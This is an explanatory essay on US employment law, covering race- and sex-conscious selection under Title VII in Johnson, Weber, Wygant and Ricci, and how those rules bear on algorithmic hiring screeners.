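# Race- and sex-aware hiring under US employment law: candidates' expectations in Johnson and Ricci, and screening algorithms

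## What Title VII says about race and sex in hiring, and how screening algorithms use them

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 is the main federal law against job discrimination. It forbids employers to discriminate by race, color, religion, sex or national origin, which lawyers call protected classes. The Supreme Court has still let some employers consider race or sex when choosing among candidates, and has stopped others. In *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987), the Court upheld a county agency's decision to promote a woman over a man under a plan that considered sex, partly because he had no firm claim to the post. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven threw out the results of a promotion exam after seeing that no Black firefighters would be promoted, and the Court ruled for the firefighters who had studied for the exam.

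Many employers now use software to help decide whom to interview. Some of its designers want it to use race or sex to find or correct bias. Lawyers and computer scientists disagree about whether such software is closer to the plan in *Johnson* or to the discarded exam in *Ricci*, and part of the disagreement is about what an applicant has a right to expect.

### Disparate treatment

Section 703, the core of Title VII (42 U.S.C. § 2000e–2), forbids employers to refuse to hire people, or to treat them worse in pay or conditions, "because of such individual's race, color, religion, sex, or national origin." An employer who treats a person differently because of a protected class breaks this rule, and the violation is called disparate treatment. Lawyers also call it intentional discrimination, though the employer need not feel any hostility. For example, a manager who turns away Black applicants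 because he thinks customers prefer white staff has discriminated intentionally.

A good business reason is not a defense to such a claim. The statute has a narrow exception for jobs where religion, sex or national origin is a genuine qualification that the business reasonably needs, but the exception does not cover race.

Title VII protects members of majority and minority groups alike. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Company* (1971), Chief Justice Burger wrote for the U.S. Supreme Court that Congress had outlawed preference for "any group, minority or majority." The Court applied the same principle in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), where it rejected the extra burden that some appeals courts had placed on plaintiffs from majority groups. In *On the Legal Compatibility of Fairness Definitions*, Xiang and Raji (2019) point out that computer science researchers tend to write as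 if "protected class" meant a minority, although white men brought many of the landmark cases.

### Disparate impact

The other kind of discrimination, established in *Griggs*, needs no intent. Duke Power ran a generating station in Draper, North Carolina, with 95 employees, 14 of them Black. The company kept its Black workers in the Labor Department, where the best-paid jobs paid less than the worst-paid jobs elsewhere in the plant. It dropped that policy in 1965, the year Title VII took effect, but workers in Labor now needed a high school diploma to move up. New employees outside Labor needed a diploma and passing scores on two aptitude tests. From September 1965, existing workers without a diploma could take two tests instead, one of general intelligence and one of mechanical comprehension.

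Duke Power applied these rules to everyone alike, and the lower courts found no intent to discriminate, but the effects differed greatly by race. According to the opinion's footnotes, reproduced on FindLaw, in 1960 34% of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. In another case, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII, had found that 58% of white candidates and 6% of Black candidates passed a set of tests that included the two Duke Power used. Duke Power had not checked whether its rules picked better workers. A vice president testified that the company judged they would improve the workforce in general, but employees who had neither finished high school nor taken the tests were doing their jobs well.

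In Griggs v. Duke Power, the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the Black employees. Chief Justice Burger wrote that an employer's good intentions do not excuse tests that work as "built-in headwinds" for minority groups and do not measure ability to do the job. Under this rule, known as disparate impact, a neutral practice that disadvantages one group more than others is unlawful unless the employer can justify it.

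In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), the Court made disparate-impact claims harder to win by requiring workers to prove that a practice had no business justification. In the Civil Rights Act of 1991, Congress reversed that part of the decision and wrote disparate impact into the text of Title VII. A disparate-impact case now has three steps.

First, the applicant has to show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. An unbalanced workforce is not enough by itself. If the parts of a selection process can't be separated for analysis, the applicant may challenge the process as a whole, which could matter for a score that blends hundreds of inputs. The usual rule of thumb for disparate impact comes from the Uniform Guidelines that the EEOC and other agencies adopted in 1978. *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues, 2019) explains that an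 employer may be at risk if one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the rate for the most successful group. If a screener passes 50 of every 100 men and 30 of every 100 women, the ratio is 0.6, which is below the 0.8 threshold. The ratio for the tests in the *Griggs* footnote was about 0.1.

Then the employer has to show that the practice is job related and consistent with business necessity. Employers commonly rely on a validation study. The study may show that scores predict some result on the job, such as sales, that the test resembles the work, as a coding exercise does for a programmer, or that the test measures a trait the job requires, such as leadership.

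An employer that passes the second step can still lose at the third if the applicant identifies an alternative practice that has less disparate impact and serves the business as well, and the employer refuses to adopt it. Software may change this step more than the other two. Finding an equally good alternative to a written test used to be slow and expensive, but the developer of a model with many inputs can try different versions at almost no cost. Raghavan and colleagues suggest that correcting a model for bias might therefore itself count as an alternative practice, so that an employer would be liable for not doing it. When they wrote, they knew of no court case on such corrections.

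As of December 2026, there is an active dispute over how demanding the second and third steps are. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a June 9 opinion by the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel for the EEOC's chair, calls the agency's long-standing approach unconstitutional and reads both steps narrowly. Under this reading, an employer needs only a rational link between the practice and a valid business purpose, and courts should presume that aptitude tests are job related. The applicant would have to prove that the proposed alternative is equally effective, taking cost into account.

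The EEOC has been moving the same way. In October, Colvin (2026) reported in *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance* that the agency had voted to withdraw its 2012 guidance on screening applicants by criminal record. According to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, the agency has also sent the White House a proposal to scrap its decades-old guidelines on hiring practices that discriminate unintentionally. None of this changes the statute. Courts do not have to accept the Justice Department's reading, and applicants can sue without the EEOC's support. *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (Burrows, 2026), by a former chair of the agency, argues that disparate-impact law remains one of the few tools for holding employers to account when automated screening goes wrong.

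### Four provisions to keep in view

Most arguments about race- and sex-aware selection involve four parts of section 703. Congress enacted subsection (j) in 1964 and the other three in 1991.

- Section 703(j): nothing in Title VII requires an employer to prefer any group because its share of the workforce differs from its share of the population or of the available workers.
- Section 703(k): this contains the three steps of a disparate-impact case, and rules out business necessity as a defense to intentional discrimination.
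- Section 703(l), the score-adjustment ban: employers may not adjust scores, use different cutoffs or otherwise alter the results of employment tests by protected class.
- Section 703(m): an employer breaks the law if a protected class was a motivating factor in an employment practice, even though other factors also motivated it.

Title VII's motivating-factor provision can apply even when race or sex was not decisive. It could therefore cover a model that gives sex a small weight among two hundred inputs.

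### Public and private employers

The Fourteenth Amendment forbids states, including their cities and counties, to deny anyone the equal protection of the laws, and the Supreme Court holds the federal government to the same standard. A city fire department must therefore follow this rule in addition to Title VII, but the rule does not bind private companies. Xiang and Raji note that people have little legal recourse against private discrimination unless a legislature has passed a law against it. In hiring, the main such law is Title VII.

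Equal protection is also narrower than Title VII in one respect, because it prohibits only intentional discrimination. The Court held in *Washington v. Davis* (1976) that a neutral law is not unconstitutional just because it affects one race more than another. So a rejected police applicant who can prove only an unequal effect may have a claim under Title VII but not under the Constitution. When a government sorts people by race, courts apply strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling reason and a very close fit between that reason and the use of race.

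*Johnson* and *Ricci* both involved public employers. In *Ricci* the Court decided the case under Title VII alone and left the constitutional question open.

### Suits from both sides

An employer whose neutral test produces a racial gap risks a disparate-impact claim. If it then uses race to close the gap, it risks a disparate-treatment claim from the people who lose out. The Court held in *Ricci* that the employer may use race this way only if it has a strong basis in evidence that it would otherwise lose the disparate-impact suit. *Don’t let Ricci v. DeStefano Hold You Back* (Salem, Desai and Gupta, 2022) calls this conflict the hiring paradox and uses Microsoft as its main example.

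In September 2020 the Labor Department's Office of Federal Contract Compliance Programs, which oversees companies with government contracts, announced a $3 million settlement with Microsoft over a complaint of hiring disparities against Asian applicants for several positions between December 2015 and November 2018. The money was for back pay and interest. After the killing of George Floyd that year, Microsoft had also announced a $150 million diversity program and a target of doubling the number of Black managers and senior staff in the United States by 2025. The office wrote to the company out of concern that this plan might discriminate by race. It also sent a letter to Wells Fargo, which had promised to double its Black leadership.

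The office's two positions do not strictly clash, though Salem and colleagues see them that way. One concerned the past hiring of Asian applicants and the other a target for Black leaders, so a company could in principle avoid both complaints. A settlement and a letter of inquiry are also not rulings on the law. Still, a company's lawyers might understandably advise it to leave a gap alone, even though that is risky too.

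### Expectations and property

In *Johnson* the Court looked for a "firmly rooted expectation" of promotion, and in *Ricci* it gave weight to the firefighters' legitimate expectations. Constitutional lawyers use very similar words for a different concept, a property interest under the due process clause, which bars the government from taking a person's property without fair procedure.

The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Board of Regents of State Colleges et al. v. Roth* (1972). David Roth taught political science at a Wisconsin state university on an appointment that ended on June 30, 1969. The university told him that it would not rehire him and gave no reason. He sued, claiming a right to a statement of reasons and a hearing. The Court held that a person has a property interest in a benefit only if he has "a legitimate claim of entitlement" to it, rather than a "unilateral expectation."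 That claim must come from an existing rule or understanding, such as a state law or a contract. Wisconsin gave teachers tenure only after four years, and Roth's terms of appointment promised nothing past June 30. He suggested that the university rehired most teachers in his position, but this did not change the outcome.

A property interest of this kind gives its holder a right to a hearing, applies only against the government, and does not depend on race or sex. In a Title VII case, a candidate's expectation instead helps the court judge how heavily an employer's race- or sex-conscious decision burdens the person who lost out. An expectation can therefore count under Title VII even if the candidate has no property interest in the job. A stranger who sends in a résumé normally has no expectation of getting the job, but still has the right under section 703(a) not to be denied it because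 of race or sex.

### How race and sex get into a screening algorithm

A screening algorithm is software that scores, ranks or filters applicants before a person decides whom to interview or hire. In April 2019, Raghavan and colleagues reviewed the websites of 18 vendors and found that 11 used questionnaires, 6 analyzed video interviews and 6 had applicants play games (some vendors did more than one). Those figures are old, and Burrows describes rapid adoption since then.

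To build such a tool, the developer first decides what to predict. Nobody can directly measure whether someone is a good employee, so the developer picks something the company has on file, such as sales, performance reviews or how long people stay. In a typical custom-built tool, current employees then take the assessment, and the developer fits a model that links their answers to their records and uses it to score new applicants. Eight of the 18 vendors built assessments from data on a client's own past and current employees. An obvious weakness of this method is that the company has no performance records for the people it turned away.

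Race or sex can enter algorithmic screening at five points. The mildest use is auditing, where the developer compares a finished model's selection rates across groups. In training, the developer can use data on race or sex to build the model, for instance to find and remove features that correlate with them, but the finished model does not take either as an input. A model can also take race or sex as an input at scoring, so that two applicants with otherwise identical files get different scores. An employer can set separate cutoffs for each group, such as passing the top tenth of each. Finally, software can attach an error range to each score, and that range may depend on the applicant's group if the evidence is less reliable for some groups than for others.

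Error ranges are the least familiar of these. Salem and colleagues imagine three candidates: Adam, a white man who scores 90%; Tia, a Latina who scores 85%; and John, another white man, who scores 83%. If the evaluation is biased between groups, an employer may be unable to say with confidence that Adam is better than Tia, but can still rank him above John. Employers already do something similar when they use banding, which treats all test scores within a set range as equal.

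The legal risk depends on where in the process an algorithm's developer or user takes race or sex into account. An audit changes nobody's score, while section 703(l) expressly forbids using separate cutoffs on a test. The vendors that Raghavan and colleagues found correcting their models did so during training, so that no individual decision would depend on the applicant's race or sex. In machine learning, "disparate treatment" often means any use of protected class in making the decision. Xiang and Raji object that the legal concept depends on intent, which an algorithm cannot have, and they doubt that it applies to software at all. This seems to go too far for hiring, because a person chose to give the model race or sex as an input, and a court can ask why.

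Deleting race and sex from the data does not prevent an algorithm from using them indirectly, because other information can stand in for them. Lawyers and computer scientists call such information a proxy. Amazon developed, but never used, a résumé screener that learned from the company's past hiring to mark applicants down for the word "women's." It could penalize graduates of women's colleges without any field for sex. In 2019 the federal housing department proposed to shield housing algorithms from disparate-impact claims if they used neither protected class nor close proxies for it. Xiang and Raji replied that leaving these variables out does not establish that an algorithm has no causal part in a disparity.

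Developers can also find and delete proxies, as some vendors do, but deleting a feature that correlates with sex makes the model less accurate if the feature also predicts performance. Proxies in video or game data may be very hard to spot. The outcome that the model predicts can also be biased. For example, if managers underrate women's work, a model that accurately predicts their ratings will favor traits that men tend to have. And a company that keeps no record of its applicants' race or sex cannot calculate its selection rates for each group, so it may not learn of a disparate impact until someone sues.

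## Weber and Johnson: a qualified candidate with no claim to the post

The Supreme Court first upheld a voluntary racial preference under Title VII in *Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979). At Kaiser Aluminum's plant in Gramercy, Louisiana, 5 of the 273 skilled craft workers (1.83%) were Black, compared with about 39% of the area's workforce. Justice William Brennan, who wrote the majority opinions in both *Weber* and *Johnson v. Transportation Agency, Santa Clara County, California, et al* (1987), attributed the gap to Kaiser's practice of hiring craft workers who were already trained, very few of whom were Black because the crafts had long excluded Black workers.

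In 1974 Kaiser and the steelworkers' union agreed that the company would train its own craft workers. A lawyer told the U.S. Supreme Court at oral argument that the new program covered 15 plants and took employees with no craft experience. At the Gramercy plant, half the places were to go to Black workers until their share of the craft jobs came close to their share of the local workforce. Brian Weber, a white employee, applied and was rejected, while Black colleagues with less seniority got in. He sued. Both lower courts agreed with him (McDonald, 1979, *United Steelworkers vs. Weber*), but the Supreme Court reversed them by five votes to two (Lewis, 2022, *United Steelworkers of America v. Weber*).

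The statute's text favored Weber, since Kaiser had plainly turned him down because of his race. Brennan relied instead on the statute's purpose. He reasoned that Congress had passed it out of concern for people shut out of good jobs, and that it would be odd if the same law stopped private employers from letting them in. He also took section 703(j), under which employers need not prefer any group, as a sign that Congress wanted to leave such choices to management. Justice William Rehnquist replied in dissent that the statute forbids any racial preference.

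The majority upheld Kaiser's plan on limited grounds, which later courts turned into a three-part test. A plan must aim to remove a manifest imbalance in a traditionally segregated kind of job. It must not unnecessarily trammel the interests of other workers. Kaiser's plan met this condition because the company fired no white workers to make room for Black ones and left half the training places open to whites. Finally, the plan must be temporary, ending once the imbalance is gone. Kaiser did not have to admit past discrimination. Such an admission would have invited lawsuits, and few employers would adopt a plan if it were required.

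### The road dispatcher's job

*Johnson* extended this test to sex and to a public employer. In December 1978 the Transportation Agency of Santa Clara County, California, adopted an affirmative action plan. Women made up 36.4% of the area's labor market and 22.4% of the agency's staff, and most of those women on staff had office jobs. None of the agency's 238 skilled craft workers was a woman. In the long run the agency wanted its workforce to mirror the area's, which would have meant about 86 women in those 238 jobs. It recognized that few women had the training for craft work, so its plan called for more realistic yearly goals. The agency did not set the first such goal for craft jobs until 1982, when it aimed to fill 3 of 55 expected openings with women.

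A year after adopting the plan, the agency advertised for a road dispatcher, who assigns crews and equipment to road jobs. The post counted as skilled craft work and required four years of dispatch or road maintenance experience with the county. Twelve employees applied, and the agency considered nine of them qualified. Two interviewers scored the nine, and the seven who scored above 70 were eligible for appointment. Paul Johnson tied for second with 75, and Diane Joyce came next with 73.

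Johnson had worked as a dispatcher for a private company before he joined the county in 1967. At the county he occasionally filled in as a dispatcher, and he did the vacant job full time for about nine months. Joyce started as an account clerk in 1970. In 1974 the agency refused to consider her for dispatcher because she had never done road maintenance, so she became the first woman to transfer to a road crew. She too had sometimes worked as a dispatcher.

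Three supervisors held a second round of interviews and recommended Johnson. Joyce had already gone to the county's affirmative action office because she doubted the panel would treat her fairly. One member had been her supervisor when she had to file a grievance to get the coveralls the men received. Another had called her a "rebel-rousing, skirt-wearing person." The county office contacted the agency's affirmative action coordinator, who recommended Joyce to the director, James Graebner. Graebner could appoint any of the seven, and he chose her. He testified that he had considered both candidates' qualifications, scores and backgrounds along with affirmative action, and had given no weight to the two-point difference.

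Johnson sued. The trial court found that he was better qualified than Joyce and that her sex had been the determining factor. It ruled for him because the plan had no end date. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reversed, and in 1987 the Supreme Court agreed with it by six votes to three. Brennan wrote that once the agency had pointed to its plan, Johnson had the burden of proving the plan invalid.

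Brennan readily found the imbalance required by the first part of the *Weber* test. He wrote that for jobs that need special training, the right comparison is with people who have that training, and that hiring straight from the 36% figure would have been "blind hiring by the numbers." But none of the 238 workers were women, so Graebner could see a problem without a refined target. On the last part of the test, Brennan accepted a plan without an end date because it reserved no jobs and its stated aim was to attain a balanced workforce, not to maintain one.

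The remaining question was the plan's effect on men. Under the plan, a woman had to compete with every other qualified candidate, and her sex could count as a plus. Brennan compared this to the way Harvard then considered race in admissions. (The Court ruled against Harvard's system in 2023, and lawyers now dispute whether *Johnson* is still good law.) Brennan then considered what Paul Johnson personally had lost.

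### Why Johnson had no firm claim

Brennan addressed Johnson's expectations in four sentences. He wrote that Johnson had "no absolute entitlement" to the post, since seven applicants were eligible and the director had authority to promote any of them. He concluded that denying Johnson the promotion upset "no legitimate, firmly rooted expectation." He added that Johnson kept his job with the same salary and seniority and could still apply for other promotions.

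As the word "thus" shows, the conclusion that Johnson had no firm expectation rests on Graebner's freedom to pick someone else. Johnson's salary and seniority come afterwards and concern a separate matter, how much he lost. The size of a loss does not depend on how strong a claim the person had to what was lost.

Johnson had good reason to expect the promotion, in the ordinary sense of "expect". He was already doing the job, the panel had recommended him, and the head of road operations wanted him. The trial court found that this official would have made the decision if the affirmative action coordinator had not stepped in. None of this counted, because Brennan was asking what Johnson was entitled to under the agency's rules, and that was only to be considered by the director. The Court had reasoned much the same way about property in *Roth*, where a teacher's likely reappointment did not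 entitle him to it.

However, showing that Johnson had no "absolute entitlement" to the post does not prove that he had no firmly rooted expectation of getting it, because an absolute entitlement is much stronger than an expectation. If directors at the agency had followed the panel's recommendation every time for twenty years, Johnson would still have had no entitlement, but he could reasonably have said that he relied on a settled practice. Brennan did not explain whether such a practice would be enough.

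Johnson kept his salary, but a promotion would presumably have raised it. Brennan noted in a footnote that the agency created a second dispatcher's post in 1983 and gave it to Johnson, but Graebner could not have counted on this when he chose Joyce. The same footnote has better evidence that men still had good prospects. Between 1978 and 1982 the agency added 111 craft jobs, and 105 of them went to men. Brennan said that a plan could be valid without such growth.

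### If the rules had required the top scorer

In *Johnson*, Paul Johnson scored higher than Joyce, the woman who got the job, but another candidate scored higher than both. A rule that the top scorer must get the job would have excluded Johnson as well as Joyce.

A better test of the reasoning is to suppose that the county's rules had required Graebner to appoint the panel's first choice, Johnson. Brennan's "thus" would then be unsupported, because the director would not have been free to choose among seven people. The comparison with Harvard would also fail. Someone who must appoint the first name on a list has nothing to weigh, so sex could not be a plus among other factors and could matter only if the director broke the rule. Brennan could still argue only that Johnson kept his old job and could try again.

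That might not have been enough to save the promotion, though *Weber* gives the agency an argument. Kaiser admitted white workers to its training program by seniority, and the Court let the company pass over a more senior white man. Justice Thurgood Marshall later described the plan in *Weber* as having "tampered with the expectations attendant to seniority" and been upheld. But Kaiser and the union set up the training program and the racial reservation in the same agreement, so nobody had been working toward a place under earlier rules. An employer that announces a plan together with its selection rules takes much less away from candidates than one that announces a strict ranking and then departs from it.

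Justice John Paul Stevens, whose vote the majority needed, wrote separately that he had never understood *Weber*'s remarks about hardship to white workers as conditions that every plan must meet. In his view, the decision left open how far employers could go. The passage on expectations therefore doesn't mean that a plan fails whenever it upsets one. Johnson would still have had a much stronger case with a binding list, and the Court would have needed a different argument to reject it.

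Brennan's looser view of ranking also depended on the kind of job. He quoted a brief from the American Society for Personnel Administration, which said that there is rarely a single best-qualified person for a job. The society argued that when an ordinary mid-level craft job has several good candidates, the final choice is subjective. If so, a two-point gap in interview scores is weak evidence of who is better qualified. Justice Antonin Scalia objected in dissent that the trial court had heard the evidence and found Johnson better qualified. He also warned that employers often defend themselves against discrimination claims by saying that they hired the better candidate, which makes little sense if nobody can tell who that is.

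### From hiring to layoffs

A year before *Johnson*, the Court struck down a plan under which people lost jobs they already had. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Wygant et al. v. Jackson Board of Education et al* (1986) concerned teachers in Jackson, Michigan. Their union contract protected the most senior teachers from layoffs, except that the share of minority teachers among those laid off could not exceed their share of the staff. The school board therefore laid off white teachers in two school years while keeping minority teachers with less seniority. Wendy Wygant and other white teachers sued under the equal protection clause. Title VII was not at issue in the Supreme Court.

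Justice Lewis Powell, who announced the decision, distinguished layoffs from hiring goals. A hiring goal spreads its burden across many people, and each usually loses only one of several opportunities. He gave the example of Marco DeFunis, who complained that the University of Washington's law school had rejected him because of his race, but who had been accepted by four other law schools. Expelling him in his third year would have been a far greater injury. Layoffs, Powell wrote, put the whole burden on particular individuals, who may have spent years in one job and one city to earn the security of seniority. He quoted two scholars who thought a worker's seniority was probably worth more than the equity in his home.

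Only two other justices joined that part of Powell's opinion. Justice Byron White wrote separately, agreeing that the board could not discharge white teachers to make room for Black teachers who had not themselves suffered discrimination. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor supplied the fifth vote for a different reason. The board had tied its hiring goal to the share of minority students, which does not show whether it had discriminated against qualified teachers. She left open whether any racial layoff plan could be constitutional. Four of the nine justices therefore objected to this kind of layoff in itself, one short of a majority.

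Marshall's dissent raised a serious difficulty for them. He argued that the contract did not cause anyone to lose a job, because the board had to lay off somebody, and whoever it was would not deserve it. The white teachers lost their place in the queue, and the law had often let employers and courts rearrange queues. Courts had given victims of discrimination extra seniority, and unions had bargained for special credit for veterans and union chairmen. The teachers, at least 80% of them white, had also ratified the Jackson clause six times. Powell answered that none of those earlier changes assigned layoffs by race. He added that the senior teachers who approved the clause had nothing to lose by it and could not give away the rights of junior colleagues.

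Read together, *Wygant*, *Weber* and *Johnson* suggest a rough scale of losses. The smallest is that of an outside applicant, who loses a chance at one job among many. Next is the loss of a place in a training program, then of a promotion, where the disappointed candidate keeps an existing job and pay. Dismissal is the most serious. In *Weber*, the Court had already counted it in Kaiser's favor that the company fired no one, so the same idea appears in the law on private employers. But *Wygant* is a constitutional case about race and *Johnson* is a Title VII case about sex, and no decision sets out the whole scale.

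The scale measures what people already hold, not what they need. An unemployed applicant turned away from a job may be much worse off than Paul Johnson, who went back to his road crew on the same pay. Powell's reasoning is convincing for someone like DeFunis, who had four other offers, but less so for a person with one realistic prospect.

It also combines the size of a loss with the strength of a claim. The Jackson teachers had a large loss and a strong claim, since they lost their livelihoods and had a contract that ranked them by seniority. An outside applicant usually has a small loss and a weak claim. Promotions are harder to classify, because the strength of the claim depends on the employer's rules. Johnson applied for a post that the director could give to any of seven people. If the rules had guaranteed him the post, he would have lost no more money, but his claim would have looked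 much more like a senior teacher's.

### O'Connor's narrower rule

O'Connor (1987) voted with the majority in *Johnson v. Transportation Agency, Santa Clara Cty* but would not join Brennan's opinion, calling its approach "expansive and ill-defined." Brennan had said that a manifest imbalance could be smaller than the disparity needed to bring a discrimination case, but not how large it must be, so a personnel manager reading the opinion would not know when a plan became lawful.

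Her own rule was that an employer must have a firm basis for believing that it needs to remedy discrimination. It does not have to prove or admit that it discriminated, because that requirement would leave it facing suits from women if it did nothing and from men if it acted. But it should be able to point to a disparity large enough for the women themselves to begin a case of systematic discrimination. She would have applied this rule to public employers under both Title VII and the Constitution.

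Under that rule the 36% goal was useless, since it assumed that women would spread themselves evenly over every occupation. O'Connor said the plan would have been unlawful if the agency had used that goal to hire. She used a figure that Johnson's lawyers conceded, that women were about 5% of the area's skilled craft workers in 1970. At that rate, women would have held about 12 of the agency's 238 skilled craft posts, but they held none. If the agency had filled those posts at random from a pool that was 5% female, the chance of hiring no women would have been about 1 in 200,000. Nobody hires at random, and many of the men probably got their jobs before 1970, so the calculation does not prove discrimination, but it shows why the absence of women can suggest it even when few women are in the pool.

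O'Connor also looked closely at how Graebner had decided. Graebner had talked to people who knew both candidates and spent several hours on the choice over a period of weeks. He testified that Johnson might have won if Joyce's experience had fallen further short of his. O'Connor thought this showed that sex was a plus, and she agreed with Scalia that a plan that automatically promoted any marginally qualified woman would break the law.

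Scalia had a good reply to her argument about the zero. The trial court had found that the agency did not discriminate against women, in the past or the present. An employer knows its own history and may have an innocent explanation for numbers from which an outsider might infer discrimination. This plan listed several reasons for the shortage, including the heavy labor and the small number of women who applied. If the agency's beliefs mattered, he wrote, the Court should have sent the case back for a trial on them.

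### Scalia's dissent

Scalia began with the text of section 703. He argued that *Weber* had replaced that text with a code of conduct invented by judges, and that the Court should overrule the decision. Brennan had pointed out that Congress had left *Weber* alone for eight years. Scalia replied that members of Congress may fail to act because they approve, but also because they cannot agree, do not care or are afraid of the issue.

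He also thought that the majority had changed the meaning of *Weber* while claiming to follow it. The crafts at Gramercy were "traditionally segregated" because unions and employers had deliberately kept Black workers out. Road crews in California had few women, in his view, mainly because long-standing social attitudes had led women not to want the work, which is different from an employer refusing to hire them. White, who had voted with the majority in *Weber*, said that he too had understood the phrase to mean deliberate exclusion, and he now wanted to overrule the case. Joyce's history fits badly with the theory that women did not want road work, since she had applied for the dispatcher's job in 1974 and then joined a road crew to qualify for it.

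Scalia also worried about incentives. Under *Griggs*, an employer with an unbalanced workforce risks an expensive lawsuit even if it would eventually win. If it can prefer women and minorities without fear of suits by men and whites, doing so is cheaper. By its terms, Title VII does not require preferences, but Scalia thought employers would adopt them anyway to protect themselves. The burden would fall on workers like Johnson, with little money and no organization behind them. Brennan answered that a plan would not necessarily protect an employer from liability.

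In the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights' *Toward an Understanding of Johnson* (1987), the commission's chairman, Clarence Pendleton, adopted a staff analysis that criticized the decision on similar grounds. The analysis added that Congress had used its Fourteenth Amendment powers when it extended Title VII to public employers in 1972, so the statute should hold them to the constitutional standard. The commission's members voted five to three against accepting the analysis.

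Scalia objected most directly to what happened to Johnson. The trial court had found that Johnson would have been promoted if he had not been a man, and that Joyce would not have been promoted if she had not been a woman. The Ninth Circuit had not overturned those findings, so they bound the Supreme Court. The trial court also found that Graebner had not looked at either candidate's application or examination records before he decided. When a lawyer asked whether he had any basis for thinking one candidate better qualified, Graebner said no. Scalia considered Graebner's testimony about looking at the whole picture self-serving, and thought the findings had implicitly rejected it. In his view, the agency really required only that the woman be minimally qualified, so Johnson was almost certain to lose even though he was entitled to have his merits weighed.

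Brennan's description of sex as one factor among several does not answer this. Sex could be one of several factors Graebner considered and also the reason Johnson lost, because a small advantage can settle a close contest, and this one was close. The majority's position must be that Title VII, as *Weber* interpreted it, allows sex to decide between two qualified people when the employer has a valid plan and the loser had no firm claim to the post. If Scalia was right about the statute, Johnson's lack of a firm claim is irrelevant, because section 703 protects a candidate from losing a job on account of sex whether or not anyone had promised it to him.

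## Ricci: test takers who relied on an announced procedure

In Santa Clara County, the director could promote any of seven candidates. New Haven, Connecticut, instead ranked candidates for promotion in its fire department by exam and told them three months ahead which chapters to study. The city threw out the results because of their racial pattern. Eighteen firefighters sued, and the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for them by five votes to four in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). Writing for the majority, Justice Anthony Kennedy mentioned the candidates' expectations three times.

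### How New Haven picked its fire officers

New Haven's charter required the city to promote on merit, as measured by job-related examinations. After each examination, a Civil Service Board certified a ranked list of those who had passed, which stayed in force for two years. The city had to fill each vacancy with one of the three highest scorers still on the list, a limit known as the rule of three. Under the city's contract with the firefighters' union, a written test counted for 60% of the total score and an oral test for 40%.

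In 2003 the city needed lieutenants and captains. It paid $100,000 to Industrial/Organizational Solutions (IOS), an Illinois company that designs examinations for police and fire departments. To learn what the jobs involved, IOS staff first interviewed captains, lieutenants and their supervisors, rode along with officers on duty, and gave questionnaires to most of the department's officers. At every stage the company oversampled minority firefighters so that the answers would not bias the tests toward white candidates.

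IOS then wrote a 100-question multiple-choice test for each rank, using training manuals and department procedures that the fire chief and assistant chief had approved. In the oral test, candidates told a panel of three assessors how they would handle hypothetical situations that called for firefighting tactics, leadership or command of an incident. All the assessors came from outside Connecticut, and each panel had two minority members.

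The city gave candidates three months to study and a list of the sources, including the specific chapters. A full set of the materials cost about $500. Frank Ricci, who is dyslexic, told the board that he had spent more than $1,000 to buy the books and pay a neighbor to read them onto tape, and had studied 8 to 13 hours a day. Benjamin Vargas, the only Hispanic plaintiff, gave up a part-time job to study, and his wife took leave from her job to look after their three children.

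### The results

The candidates took the tests in November and December 2003. The last column of the table shows how many scored high enough for the city to consider them for the positions vacant at the time.

| Rank | Group | Candidates | Passed | Pass rate | Ratio to white pass rate | Within reach of a vacant post |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lieutenant | White | 43 | 25 | 58.1% | | 10 |
| Lieutenant | Black | 19 | 6 | 31.6% | 0.54 | 0 |
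| Lieutenant | Hispanic | 15 | 3 | 20.0% | 0.34 | 0 |
| Captain | White | 25 | 16 | 64.0% | | 7 |
| Captain | Black | 8 | 3 | 37.5% | 0.59 | 0 |
| Captain | Hispanic | 8 | 3 | 37.5% | 0.59 | 2 |

All four ratios are well below the four-fifths rule of thumb. The groups of captain candidates were small, but even if one more Black candidate had passed, the ratio would have been only 0.78.

The city had eight lieutenant posts and seven captain posts to fill. Each time it promoted one of the top three candidates on a list, the next person moved into the top three, so it could consider the top ten candidates for lieutenant and the top nine for captain. The highest-ranked Black candidates were 13th for lieutenant and 15th for captain, and the highest-ranked Hispanic candidate for lieutenant was 26th. Further vacancies during the two years the lieutenant list was valid would have let the city consider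 at least three Black candidates, so the list did not shut Black firefighters out altogether. For captain, the city could consider two of the eight Hispanic candidates, or 25%, compared with 28% of white candidates, a much smaller gap than in pass rates.

### The city's refusal to certify

The Civil Service Board held five meetings between January and March 2004 to decide whether to certify the results. Some firefighters threatened to sue if it did, and others if it did not. The city's lawyer, Thomas Ude, argued against certification. The head of the IOS team, Chad Legel, defended the tests as neutral.

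The board also heard from Christopher Hornick, an industrial psychologist whose firm competed with IOS and who had not studied the tests in detail. He thought the city could find better fire officers with less racial disparity by using an assessment center, where candidates act out typical job tasks. But he called the existing tests "reasonably good" and suggested that the city might certify the list and change its methods next time.

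One board member did not vote and the other four split evenly, so the results did not stand. Seventeen white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter, who had all passed, sued under Title VII and the equal protection clause. In *Ricci v DeStefano* (2011), a law review article that attacks the ruling, Brodin counts 20 plaintiffs in all. New Haven's chief lawyer told Brodin that 14 of them would have been promoted if the city had followed rank order. Four had scored too low for promotion, and two had failed.

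### Why the city lost

The district judge ruled for the city without a trial, and the appeals court adopted her reasoning in a single paragraph. She held that wanting to avoid a test with a racially unequal effect is not an intent to discriminate. She also reasoned that the city had treated everyone alike, because it discarded every score and promoted nobody.

Kennedy replied that this reasoning was based on the city's aim and left out what the city did to achieve it. The city had examined the results by race and rejected them because white candidates had done better. Title VII forbids such a race-based decision unless the employer has a valid defense.

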